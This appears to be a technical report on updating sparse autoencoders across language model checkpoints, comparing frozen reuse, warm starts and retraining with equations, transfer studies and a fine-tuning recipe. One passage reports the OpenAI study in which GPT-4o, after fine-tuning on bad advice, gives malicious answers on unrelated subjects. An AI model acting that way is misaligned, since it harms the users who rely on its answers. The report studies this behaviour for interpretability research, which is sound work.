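# Updating a sparse autoencoder from an earlier model checkpoint instead of training it from scratch

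## What a sparse autoencoder is and why a new checkpoint puts it in doubt

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites a language model's internal activity as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Researchers use SAEs to study language models because many of these directions correspond to something a person can name, such as a landmark or a bug in code. An SAE is trained on the activity of one version of a model. Further training changes that activity, so the SAE's users must keep it as it is, adjust it, or build a new one. Adjusting it means starting the new SAE from the old one's weights, so that every direction keeps its number in the set. A direction's meaning may still change, and the value of earlier work with the SAE depends on whether it does.

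### Activations and checkpoints

A transformer, the usual kind of language model, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers called its embedding. Each layer in turn computes something from the list and adds the result back to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. At any depth, it is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. An activation is the value of the residual stream, or of a single layer's output, for one token at one depth.

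The individual numbers in an activation mean little on their own. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the residual stream, and rotate every weight matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, without changing the model's behaviour, so none of the stream's axes is special. The neurons inside a layer do have fixed axes, but they are hard to interpret because a single neuron can respond to unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A possible cause is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. This works as long as few concepts are present at once. If the hypothesis holds, interpreting an activation means finding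 those combinations and working out which few are present, which an SAE attempts to do.

A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, saved at one point in training. Developers save many checkpoints during pretraining, the long stage in which a model learns to predict the next token of a huge body of text. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues the text it is given. Further training on instructions and dialogues turns the base model into a chat model, which answers the user. Two neighbouring pretraining checkpoints differ only in how much of the same training they have had. A chat model differs from its base model in its weights and also in the text it processes, which in use is mostly conversations. An SAE trained on an earlier checkpoint can therefore fit a later one badly because the weights have changed, because the text has changed, or both.

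### The equations

Let $\mathbf{x}$ be an activation of $n$ numbers, and let the SAE have $M$ features, with $M$ much larger than $n$. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, a large public release of SAEs for Google's Gemma 3 models, write the encoder and the decoder as

$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}.$$

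The encoder produces $M$ non-negative numbers, one per feature, nearly all of them zero. The decoder multiplies each number by its feature's direction and adds up the results to give the reconstruction, $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$. Row $i$ of $W_{\text{enc}}$, with its bias, determines when feature $i$ fires and how strongly. Column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$, the decoder vector, is the feature's direction. The number $i$ is the feature index, and the full set of directions is the dictionary. The largest dictionary in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), trained on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, had about 34 million features, with fewer than 300 active on an average token.

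Training minimises a loss with two parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda\, S(\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})).$$

The squared error penalizes inaccurate reconstruction, $S$ penalizes feature activity, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly $S$ counts relative to the squared error. SAE designs differ mainly in how they keep most features at zero.

- An L1 penalty makes $S$ the sum of the feature activations, so any activity has a price and weak activations fall to zero.
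- TopK, the method of Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, keeps the $k$ largest activations on each token, zeroes the rest and needs no sparsity penalty.
- JumpReLU, which Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, introduced for SAEs, gives each feature a learned threshold, zeroes everything below it, and charges for the number of active features whatever their size.

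A toy case shows the arithmetic. Take activations of two numbers and a dictionary of three features, with decoder vectors $\mathbf{d}_1 = (1, 0)$, $\mathbf{d}_2 = (0, 1)$ and $\mathbf{d}_3 = (-0.6, -0.8)$. Suppose feature 1 stands for place names, feature 2 for the past tense and feature 3 for computer code. The encoder uses the same three directions with a bias of −0.2 each, the decoder bias is zero, and $\sigma$ is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. For the activation $\mathbf{x} = (3, 1)$:

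$$f_1 = 3 - 0.2 = 2.8, \qquad f_2 = 1 - 0.2 = 0.8, \qquad f_3 = \text{ReLU}(-1.8 - 0.8 - 0.2) = 0,$$

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = 2.8\,(1,0) + 0.8\,(0,1) = (2.8,\ 0.8).$$

In words, the token is strongly a place name, slightly past tense, and not code. The squared error is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. The L1 penalty is 3.6, so with $\lambda = 0.1$ the loss is 0.44.

The reconstruction falls 0.2 short on both axes because the negative bias that suppresses stray weak activity also reduces every genuine activation by the same amount. Rajamanoharan and colleagues set out to remove this defect. With thresholds of 0.2 instead of biases, the features fire at 3, 1 and 0, which reconstructs the activation exactly. A TopK version with $k = 1$ and no bias would keep only feature 1 and return (3, 0).

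### Measuring the fit

Explained variance compares the SAE's error with that of a lazy baseline that predicts the average activation every time:

$$\text{explained variance} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|\mathbf{x} - \bar{\mathbf{x}}\|^2}.$$

If the mean squared error is 0.5 and activations lie at an average squared distance of 5 from their mean, the SAE explains 90% of the variance. Raw error is a poor substitute for this percentage because, as *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) notes, later layers tend to have larger activations and hence larger errors. Further training can also change the variance of the activations as well as the SAE's error, so the same raw error may be a different fraction of the variance at a new checkpoint.

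L0 is the average number of features active on a token (on the toy token the count is two). Explained variance means little without L0, since an SAE can usually reconstruct activations better by using more features. A change in L0 on a new checkpoint can also be a sign that the SAE fits poorly. The features of an old JumpReLU SAE may fire on many more tokens, or far fewer, because its thresholds suit the old activations. A TopK SAE still picks $k$ features per token, so its L0 doesn't change and any misfit shows up in the reconstruction instead.

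Neither number reveals whether the missing part of an activation matters to the model. To find out, researchers splice the reconstruction in: they run the model, replace the activation with $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ partway through, and record how much worse the model predicts the next token. McDougall and colleagues report the increase in cross-entropy loss, the standard penalty for wrong predictions. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a suite of tests for SAEs, use a ratio, the loss recovered:

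$$\frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0},$$

where $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the untouched model's loss, $H^*$ the loss with the reconstruction in place, and $H_0$ the loss when the activation is set to zero. The ratio flatters. Zeroing the residual stream wrecks a model, as Gao and colleagues observe, so even a poor reconstruction looks good beside it. With invented losses of 2.0 for the model, 2.5 with the SAE and 12 with zeros, the score is 95%, though half a unit of extra loss is a serious deterioration. Gao and colleagues prefer to ask how much pretraining compute would produce a model with the spliced model's loss.

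These measures evaluate the dictionary as a whole. A single feature is usually compared across two checkpoints by the cosine similarity of its decoder vectors, which is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. In the toy dictionary, features 1 and 3 have a cosine similarity of −0.6. This calculation does not use the encoder, so a feature can fire on different tokens at the two checkpoints even if its decoder vectors have a cosine similarity of 1. Drift in the decoder vector and drift in the firing pattern (the tokens on which the feature is active, and how strongly) therefore need separate measurements.

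### Labels and what hangs on an index

Training does not label a sparse autoencoder's features. Researchers add labels afterwards, now mostly automatically. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) recorded feature activations over 10 million tokens of text. For each feature, they showed a language model 40 snippets of 32 tokens, with the activating tokens marked, and had it write a short description. They scored each description by how accurately a language model, given only that description, could tell snippets that activate the feature from snippets that do not. They estimated that writing the descriptions costs $200 per million features.

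A label is therefore a summary of a feature's firing pattern at one checkpoint, and often an imprecise one. Paulo and colleagues warn that labels based on the strongest examples tend to be specific but miss the weaker ones, while labels based on examples of every strength can be too broad to be informative. For example, Templeton and colleagues named a feature after the Golden Gate Bridge because its strongest activations are nearly all references to the bridge, but its weaker activations include similar bridges and other tourist attractions. *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity*, a set of reading notes, objects that most of the time the feature is active, the text has nothing to do with the bridge. A label that scores badly at a new checkpoint may also have scored badly at the old one, so we need both scores to tell whether it has become less accurate.

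New machine-written labels cost only $200 per million. The work that people build on top of them is harder to replace, and all of it refers to features by index. The bridge feature, for example, is 34M/31164353, which means entry 31,164,353 of the 34-million-feature dictionary. Templeton and colleagues steered Claude with it by fixing that entry's activation at ten times its usual maximum. A steering vector taken from an SAE is a decoder column, scaled and added to the residual stream. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) picked out features that fire often and strongly on the words of a refusal, then used them to push Alibaba's Qwen3 models towards refusing. Circuit analyses, which trace the features that lead to a given output, also list features by index. For example, 1M/697189 is recorded as one of the features that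 contribute most when Claude executes code that adds numbers. Each index identifies a row and a column of weights, so if a different feature comes to occupy them, the index will still be valid but will refer to the wrong feature.

### Why an index can survive and its meaning change

Training from scratch destroys the pointers at once. It begins from random weights; McDougall and colleagues, for example, draw the decoder vectors at random, scale them to length 1 and copy them into the encoder. The loss is the same for any ordering of the features. Swapping features 1 and 3 in the toy dictionary changes the activations to 0, 0.8 and 2.8 but leaves the reconstruction and the loss unchanged. Which concept ends up in which slot therefore depends on the starting weights and the order of the data, both of which follow from the seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices. Paulo and Belrose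 (2025) found in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* that SAEs from different seeds also learn partly different features, so reordering the slots afterwards would not fully repair the pointers.

A warm start avoids the shuffle because the new SAE begins with the old weights, and gradient descent changes the numbers in row $i$ and column $i$ without moving them to another slot. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* that these numbers should also need to change only a little. One step of gradient descent changes the model's weights by the learning rate $\eta$ times the gradient. If the gradient's length never exceeds $G$, and an activation changes by at most $L$ times the change in the weights, then one step moves the activation by at most $\eta L G$, which is tiny when $\eta$ is tiny.

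This bound covers only one step. Checkpoints can be thousands of steps apart, and over $N$ steps the bound grows to $N\eta L G$, which may be too large to guarantee anything. Xu and colleagues describe the assumption as idealised. The argument makes a warm start reasonable between close checkpoints, but it doesn't establish how close they need to be.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that further training rotated the whole residual stream by 90 degrees and adjusted all the other weights to match. The model would behave as before, but the toy token's activation would now be (−1, 3). The old SAE would give feature activations of 0 for place names, 2.8 for the past tense and 0 for code. Feature 2's label would now be wrong, even though its weights would not have changed. Real training is unlikely to produce such a clean rotation, but smaller shifts of the same kind would make labels less accurate.

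Retraining the SAE can also leave a feature with a label that no longer fits. Gradient descent may move the feature to a nearby direction that lowers the loss more. Another feature may start firing in its place on some inputs, an effect that Karvonen and colleagues describe as absorption. For example, a feature for words beginning with S can fire on nearly all such words but fail on an arbitrary few that a more specific feature has taken over. Some features also stop firing during training, and Bricken and colleagues periodically reset the encoder weights of these dead features to match data that the SAE reconstructs badly. Doing this during a warm start puts a new feature in an old slot, and the old label stays attached unless somebody removes it.

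### The choices at a new checkpoint

Frozen reuse applies the old SAE to the new model without changing its weights, so it requires no training and the decoder vectors do not drift. The old labels and steering vectors can still be applied, but they are valid only if the model still represents its concepts in the same directions. A frozen dictionary also has no spare entries for whatever the model has since learned.

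A warm start should give most of the fit of a new SAE with a fraction of the training, while keeping each dictionary entry at the same index. McDougall and colleagues initialized each of their chat-model SAEs from its base-model counterpart, then trained it on conversations in which Gemma generated the replies. They did this to speed up convergence, control sparsity more steadily, and be able to compare the two SAEs directly. That comparison requires entry $i$ of one dictionary to still correspond to entry $i$ of the other, which the procedure makes likely but does not enforce.

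Training from scratch doesn't assume that the new checkpoint organises its concepts as the old one did, so the new dictionary can reflect any differences, and no feature keeps a slot merely because it was in the old dictionary. But this option takes the most compute, and the new features come in arbitrary order. Researchers then have to search the new dictionary for the features behind every existing label, steering vector and circuit, and some of those features may not be there.

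## Testing the old dictionary on the new checkpoint before retraining it

The old SAE can be tested with only forward passes, by running the new checkpoint and measuring how well the unchanged SAE fits its activations. The results show whether the SAE needs retraining and, if so, whether the poor fit comes from the text or the weights.

### How to run the test

The old SAE never reconstructed the old checkpoint's activations perfectly, so its scores on the new checkpoint are hard to interpret without its scores on the old one as a baseline. The test is to run both checkpoints on the same tokens, apply the unchanged SAE to both sets of activations, and compare explained variance, L0 and the model's loss when the reconstruction replaces the original activations. Each layer of interest needs a separate test, because SAEs can fit well in the middle of a model and badly near its output.

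L0, the average number of features active per token, can reveal damage that explained variance understates. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) applies old SAEs to models after pruning, which sets some of a model's weights to zero. On the intact Gemma 3 1B, the SAE explained 98.9% of the variance with an L0 of 11.4. After pruning removed the smallest half of the weights, the SAE still explained 92.3%, but L0 had fallen by more than half, to 4.5.

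A new checkpoint often comes with new text, as when a base model becomes a chat model. To separate the two, let $U(m, t)$ be the unexplained variance on model $m$ and text $t$. The total increase then splits into two parts:

$$\underbrace{U(\text{old}, \text{new text}) - U(\text{old}, \text{old text})}_{\text{effect of the text}} \;+\; \underbrace{U(\text{new}, \text{new text}) - U(\text{old}, \text{new text})}_{\text{effect of the weights}}.$$

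If the change in text accounts for most of the increase, the SAE was already unsuited to conversations before the model changed. Running the new model on the old text as well shows whether the share of the increase attributed to each change depends on which change is made first.

The last check is to plot each token's error against the length of its activation. A few tokens, typically the marker that opens a text, have enormous activations and can dominate an average. If 0.2% of tokens have activations ten times as long as the rest, they account for about a sixth of the total squared length. Reporting the scores with and without these tokens shows how much they affect the result.

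### Early results on chat models and other fine-tunes

In 2024, researchers first tested whether an SAE could be moved between a base model and its chat version without retraining. They used Mistral-7B, Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma v1 2B, training one SAE on a middle layer of each base model and another on the same layer of its chat version, then applying each SAE to the other model. When SAE reconstructions replaced the activations in Mistral's chat model, the base SAE gave almost the same loss as the chat model's own SAE, although it used more features per token. Results on Qwen were similar. The transfer failed on Gemma, whose base and chat weights differed by an unusually large amount.

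In both successful cases, the SAEs could not reconstruct the other model's outlier activations, which occurred on under 1% of tokens (about 0.2% in Mistral), mostly opening markers and line breaks. Errors there spread through the rest of the computation, so the researchers excluded these tokens from the main comparison. Applying the SAEs to every token will therefore give worse results than that comparison shows. A short fine-tuning run, described in the next section, fixed the problem.

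Kutsyk and colleagues (2024), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?*, extended the test to models fine-tuned for a single subject. They compared Mistral-7B with a version trained on mathematics, and Gemma v1 2B with a chat version that had received further training on Python code. Even after they filtered out the outliers, the results differed sharply:

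| | Mistral, base | Mistral, mathematics | Gemma, base | Gemma, Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 83 | 90 | 54 | 85 |
| Loss added by the SAE | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.51 | 4.21 |
| Explained variance | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.97 | −10.27 |

A negative explained variance means that the SAE did worse than predicting the average activation. Its squared error on the Python model was about eleven times the variance. The low cosine similarity between the base and fine-tuned Gemma models' activations was a warning sign, averaging 0.67 compared with 0.96 for Mistral. These measurements all used the SAEs' original training text, so the Mistral result does not show how well the SAE would do on mathematics.

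The two measures of fit also diverge in the Mistral columns, where the added loss hardly changed but the unexplained variance rose from 32% to 42%. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, found a similar discrepancy on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. Their base SAEs added almost as little loss as SAEs trained on the chat model, but left more variance unexplained. They suggest that fine-tuning mostly reweights old features and adds some chat-specific ones that matter little for predicting the next token. If so, a base SAE can add little loss and still miss the features that a researcher studying chat behaviour wants to find.

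Added loss is also hard to compare across two models because one may be more tolerant of errors. In *Llama Scope* (2024), a layer-15 SAE added 0.162 to the loss of Llama 3.1 8B but only 0.090 to that of its chat version, at the same L0. The paper attributes the smaller increase to the chat task being more robust to disturbance, and warns against reading it as a better fit. Similar increases can be uninformative too. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (Farrell, Lau and Conmy, 2024) reports increases of 0.863 on base Gemma 2 2B and 0.886 on its chat version, and takes this to show that the SAE transfers. The SAE does about equally well on both models, but increases this large mean that it loses a good deal of information on both.

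### Six model pairs, with text and weights separated

In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test on base and chat versions of six models: Gemma 2 (2B and 9B), Llama 3 (3B and 8B) and Qwen2.5 (3B and 7B). They trained a TopK SAE at each of three depths in each base model, using 2 billion tokens of web text. Each SAE had 65,536 features, with 100 active per token. They then measured unexplained variance for the base model on web text, the base model on conversations, and the chat model on conversations.

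Switching from web text to conversations raised unexplained variance by about 5%. Switching from the base model to the chat model added another 2–3%, for a total of 7–8%. Most of the increase therefore came from the change in text. The Qwen models showed very little increase, which the researchers attribute to the large amount of conversation in Qwen's pretraining data.

The SAEs transferred from the base models did about 9% worse than SAEs trained directly on the chat models. That gap may understate the benefit of a new SAE, because the chat SAEs were trained on only 0.5 billion tokens, a quarter as many as the base SAEs. But the chat SAEs were trained on conversations and the base SAEs were not, so part of the gap might disappear if the base SAEs were trained on conversations too.

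A good average could simply reflect similar activations. To check this, Galichin and colleagues ran both versions of each model on the same 10 million tokens of web text and kept only the tokens on which the two activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9. These made up 13–17% of tokens, depending on depth. On them, the researchers computed two ratios. The explained ratio compares the SAE's error on the chat activation with the distance between the two models' activations:

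$$\text{ER} = \frac{\text{MSE}(\mathbf{x}_{\text{chat}}, \hat{\mathbf{x}}_{\text{chat}})}{\text{MSE}(\mathbf{x}_{\text{chat}}, \mathbf{x}_{\text{base}})}.$$

A value below 1 means that the SAE's reconstruction is closer to the chat activation than the base activation is. The intersection ratio is the number of features active in both models divided by the number active in either:

$$\text{IR} = \frac{|f_{\text{base}} \cap f_{\text{chat}}|}{|f_{\text{base}} \cup f_{\text{chat}}|}.$$

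ER ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 and IR from 0.1 to 0.5. If each model has 100 active features, the two share about 18 at an IR of 0.1 and about 67 at an IR of 0.5. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning changes when existing features fire and seldom requires new ones. They call this feature drift, which this report calls drift in the firing pattern.

The ratios support a weaker conclusion than that. The tokens were chosen because the two models disagree on them, so a reconstruction can easily be closer to the new activation than the base activation is. If two activations have equal length and a cosine similarity below 0.9, the squared distance between them is more than 20% of their squared length, so an ER of 0.3–0.7 still leaves a squared error of at least 6–14% of that squared length. That error could include new features that the old dictionary lacks. A low IR is also hard to interpret without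 knowing how much the active features would overlap for two equally different activations from a single model. TopK has a sharp cutoff, so a slight change in the activation can drop features ranked near 100th.

As a case study, they examined refusal in Gemma 2 2B. In both the base model and the chat model, they measured how much more strongly each feature of the base SAE fired on harmful instructions than on harmless ones, just before the model's reply. Only 5 features ranked in the top 64 for both models. Combined, the chat model's top 64 features were also closer to the direction known to govern refusal (cosine similarity 0.51) than the base model's were (0.34).

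All 128 entries on these lists come from one dictionary with fixed weights and indices. A researcher who reused the base model's list for the chat model would have missed 59 of the chat model's top 64 entries. Some of the mismatch may come from formatting, since the chat prompts used the chat template and the base prompts ended in a plain line break. But anyone moving from a base model to a chat model will face the same formatting difference.

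### Small shifts in activations, large shifts in features

Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, found a contrast between activations and features after much lighter training. The starting point was the chat version of Gemma 3 1B, with public SAEs trained on that same model. Chopra fine-tuned separate copies on logical inference, arithmetic word problems, refusing harmful requests and calling software tools. The first three had 2,000 training examples each and the last had 50. On held-out examples, Chopra compared the activations before and after fine-tuning, and then compared the SAE codes, meaning the lists of feature activations that the frozen encoder produced. The average cosine similarities at the end of training were:

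| Fine-tuning task | Activations, layer 7 | SAE codes, layer 7 | Activations, layer 22 | SAE codes, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical inference | 0.996 | 0.874 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| Arithmetic | 0.996 | 0.894 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Refusal | 0.998 | 0.898 | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Tool calling | 0.999 | 0.949 | 0.976 | 0.873 |

Thresholds can produce such a contrast. In these JumpReLU SAEs, a feature just above its threshold fires at full value, while one just below doesn't fire at all. Suppose the toy dictionary from the previous section has no biases and a threshold of 1 for every feature, and fine-tuning moves an activation from (1.1, 0.9) to (0.9, 1.1). The two activations have a cosine similarity of 0.98, but only feature 1 fires before the move and only feature 2 fires after it, so the codes have a similarity of 0. Real codes contain many features, and presumably most aren't so close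 to their thresholds, but those that are can switch on or off in the same way.

A similarity of 0.960 is also a bigger change than it sounds, because the new activation has a component perpendicular to the old one that is 28% of the new activation's length. If activations at a layer share a large average component, their similarity will be high even when they differ in everything else.

Chopra did not include a control that shifts the activations randomly by the same amount. This control would move the original activations in random directions until their similarity fell to 0.960, then measure the codes. If the code similarity also fell to about 0.56, the drop would reflect the encoder's sensitivity, and we would learn little from it about fine-tuning. If it stayed near 0.9, fine-tuning would be moving activations specifically along directions that the features detect. In the table, tool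 calling moved the layer-22 activations slightly more than refusal training did but changed the codes much less, which suggests that the size of the shift isn't the only factor. However, the four tasks used different test examples, so this comparison can't replace the control.

The similarity of 0.557 comes from the largest dictionary, which has 262,144 features. In a dictionary that size, a feature may be replaced by a neighbour with almost the same meaning, so the figure doesn't mean that nearly half the labels are wrong. It does mean that a modest change in the activation can cause a large change in the list of features active on a given token, which is a problem for any analysis that relies on these lists.

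### Depth

In Chopra's table, both similarities are lower at layer 22 than at layer 7. *Llama Scope* tested SAEs at all 32 layers of the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B and found significant deterioration in added loss or L0 only at the last layer.

In *DLM-Scope*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) saw the same pattern in Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, which generates text by filling in masked tokens over several passes. They trained matching SAEs on the base and instruction-tuned versions at layers 1, 5, 10, 14, 23 and 27, then inserted both into the instruction-tuned model. Up to layer 23, the base model's SAE affected the loss almost exactly as the instruction-tuned model's SAE did. At layer 27, the base model's SAE did worse, and the gap was much larger when the model was writing replies to instructions.

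A plausible reason is that activations near the output mainly determine the next words, and instruction tuning directly changes which words the model produces. Whatever the cause, a good result at a middle layer is no evidence that the old dictionary will work at the last one. Galichin and colleagues used layers no deeper than about 75% of the way through their models, so their 7–9% may not hold at the last layer.

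### Why good reconstruction is not enough

The toy dictionary shows how an SAE can pass every standard test with its labels wrong. The squared error would have revealed the 90-degree rotation in the previous section, because it rises from 0.08 to 1.04. Suppose training had instead swapped the two axes, an equally artificial change, so that (3, 1) becomes (1, 3). The SAE now returns (0.8, 2.8), with a squared error of 0.08 and the same two active features. The spliced-in loss would not change either. But the two features have exchanged meanings, so under the old labels a token that is strongly a place name now looks strongly past tense.

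An SAE can reconstruct an activation using any combination of directions that adds up to it. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests SAEs whose decoder directions were random and fixed throughout training. These SAEs matched fully trained ones on cross-entropy loss when spliced into a model. Researchers still commonly rely on such reconstruction measures. For example, *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) applies base SAEs to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, citing earlier transfer results and checking L0, explained variance and loss recovered.

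A more direct test is to record a feature's activations on the same tokens in both models and correlate them. Kutsyk and colleagues did this for a sample of features and found an average correlation of 0.958 between Mistral and its mathematics version, and 0.39 between Gemma and its Python version. About 10% of the sampled features in the Gemma pair still had correlations above 0.8, so a few may have survived even though reconstruction had collapsed.

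A low correlation may mean that the direction now stands for something else, or that it stands for the same concept but the new model computes that concept on different tokens. To find out which, someone has to read the text on which the feature now fires and test what the feature does. A later section covers how to do this for a whole set of labels.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) studied why GPT-4o, after fine-tuning on bad advice in one narrow subject, gives malicious answers on unrelated ones. They trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on the base model and applied it, without retraining, to the chat version before and after the bad-advice training. From the 1,000 features whose activation rose most, they kept the ten that most strongly controlled the behaviour when used to steer the model. They interpreted these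 ten by looking at the pretraining text and chats that activated them most. One, which they named "toxic persona", separated all the misaligned models in their comparison from the aligned ones.

Reusing the frozen dictionary worked well here partly because the researchers used it to generate candidates, then tested each candidate's effect in the models they were studying instead of relying on inherited labels. The fine-tuning was also brief. They caution that longer training might require other tools, such as crosscoders, which learn one dictionary from several models at once.

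### Choosing what to do next

No experiment has established cutoffs for these measures, so the choice depends on the pattern of results and on what the SAE is for.

Using the old dictionary without retraining it is reasonable when explained variance and L0 at the layer in question stay close to their old values on the new text, and most features still fire on the same tokens. Mistral's mathematics version nearly meets these conditions, although its explained variance fell by ten points. The old dictionary can also be used to find old features that have become more active, as in the OpenAI study, provided that someone checks the few features that matter.

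A warm start makes more sense when the SAE fits noticeably worse but most of its features still behave as before. It is especially promising if the errors come from outlier tokens or from a kind of text the SAE never saw, since a modest amount of training on the right activations may fix both. A large change in L0 also favors a warm start, because it suggests that the thresholds need adjusting.

Training a new SAE is worth considering when the old one's reconstruction collapses and few features keep their firing patterns. On the base version of Gemma, 48% of features had never fired, but nearly all of these fired on the Python version. Most of the sampled working features correlated poorly with their activity on the base model. A warm start from such a dictionary might still save compute, but it would preserve feature indices whose labels mostly no longer apply. Training from scratch is also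 worth considering at the last layer, or when the aim is to find concepts the model has just learned.

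## Fine-tuning the old dictionary: recipe and savings

In the 2024 experiment on Mistral-7B, the researchers fine-tuned the base SAE on the chat model's activations, which repaired its errors on outlier tokens. This took 1/160 as many tokens as training from scratch, but the figure doesn't count several other resources the method requires, and the comparison lacks an important control.

### The Mistral warm start

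The SAE had about 131,000 features and read the residual stream at layer 16. The researchers trained it further on chat-model activations and compared it with a chat SAE they had trained from random weights.

| | From scratch | Warm start |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 800 million | 5 million |
| Batch size | 4,096 | 256 |
| Weight updates (tokens divided by batch size) | about 195,000 | about 19,500 |
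| L1 penalty | raised gradually at the start | full strength throughout |

The warm start used the same peak learning rate as the original training. The rate rose linearly over the first 5% of the run and fell to zero over the last 20%. These settings were the researchers' first attempt, and they expected tuning to improve them.

With the outlier tokens included, the two SAEs had similar explained variance, squared error and effect on the model's loss, but the fine-tuned SAE had notably fewer active features (a lower L0).

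The result covers one layer of one model. Both the fine-tuning and the test used the Pile, a general text collection, so we can't tell how well the SAE fits conversations. The researchers didn't test whether the fine-tuned features were as interpretable as those of the new SAE, and they acknowledged that the fine-tuned SAE would be less useful if its features were less interpretable. They also didn't check whether the features still matched their base-model labels. The frozen SAE had failed mainly on under 1% of tokens, so there may have been little for fine-tuning to fix.

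McDougall and colleagues warm-started all their chat-model SAEs, but their technical paper doesn't state how many tokens this took. The paper cites the Mistral experiment as evidence that such transfer preserves interpretability, but that experiment didn't measure interpretability.

### One warm start, step by step

The new SAE needs copies of the old encoder, decoder, both bias vectors and, for a JumpReLU SAE, the thresholds. McDougall and colleagues start new thresholds at 0.001, so leaving the old ones out would probably begin the run with far too many active features. Published weights can also differ from what the training code expects. For example, during training the same team subtracts the decoder bias from each activation before encoding it, then folds that subtraction into the encoder's parameters before release. Code that subtracts the bias again will shift every input. Checking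 before the first update that the copied SAE reproduces the frozen SAE's scores on both checkpoints can catch such mistakes.

**Matching the scale.** McDougall and colleagues divide activations by a constant so that their mean squared length is 1, then rescale the trained SAE to work on raw activations. When fine-tuning an old SAE, you can keep the old constant or compute a new one. If the new activations are 20% longer and the constant stays the same, features will fire more strongly, and some that were inactive will cross their thresholds. A new constant avoids this, but outliers can distort it. Suppose 0.2% of the new model's activations are ten times as long as the rest, and the old model had no such outliers. The mean squared length rises by about 20%, so the new constant shrinks every ordinary activation by about 9%. Computing the constant from ordinary tokens alone avoids this distortion.

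The fine-tuning text should resemble whatever people will analyse with the SAE. The Mistral researchers suggested using instruction data with replies from the chat model as a next step. McDougall and colleagues did this with user prompts from two public chat datasets. Training only on conversations may make the SAE worse on other text, so it is sensible to mix in some of the data it was first trained on.

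**Setting the learning rate.** McDougall and colleagues use a learning rate of 0.00007 for all their runs and reach it gradually over the first 1,000 steps. This warm-up matters because of how Adam, the usual optimiser, works. Adam divides each gradient by a running estimate of its typical size. At the first update it has no history, so it moves every weight that has a gradient by about the full learning rate, however small the gradient is. For a decoder vector of 4,096 numbers and length 1, a learning rate of 0.00005 gives a first movement of

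$$0.00005 \times \sqrt{4096} = 0.0032.$$

A hundred such steps in the same direction would reduce the vector's cosine similarity with its starting value to about 0.95. A lower initial learning rate limits this movement while Adam's moment estimates settle.

**Restoring the optimiser state.** Adam's running estimates can also come from the old training run, if someone saved them. But they describe gradients on the old activations, and an SAE released as weights alone doesn't include them. Starting with fresh estimates and a warm-up is simpler.

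**Setting the sparsity penalty.** Training from scratch often raises the penalty gradually so that features have time to form. Warm-started features are already sparse, so lowering the penalty and raising it again could make them fire more widely and then force them back, with no benefit. But the old penalty may produce a different L0 on the new activations. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, holds L0 steady by raising the penalty by 0.1% whenever L0 is above its target and lowering it by the same percentage whenever L0 is below. The mismatch was larger for McDougall and colleagues, who built dictionaries spanning several layers from single-layer SAEs, because the combined L0 was too high. They began with a high target and lowered it over 50,000 steps.

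A feature may stop firing because the new model no longer represents what it detected, or because the fine-tuning text doesn't cover that subject. Running the new model on the old text helps to tell which. Anyone who resets a dead feature should record its index and remove its old label. McDougall and colleagues say that moving from a base model to a chat model typically doesn't require resetting many features.

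**Deciding when to stop.** The Mistral run had a fixed length. Trying several lengths is more informative, with plots of explained variance and L0 on held-out text and of each decoder vector's cosine similarity to its starting value. Once the fit levels off, further training may move features without improving anything. A later section covers how to measure this drift.

### What the 160-fold saving leaves out

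The figure of 160 is 800 million tokens divided by 5 million. The warm start used smaller batches, so the number of weight updates fell only tenfold.

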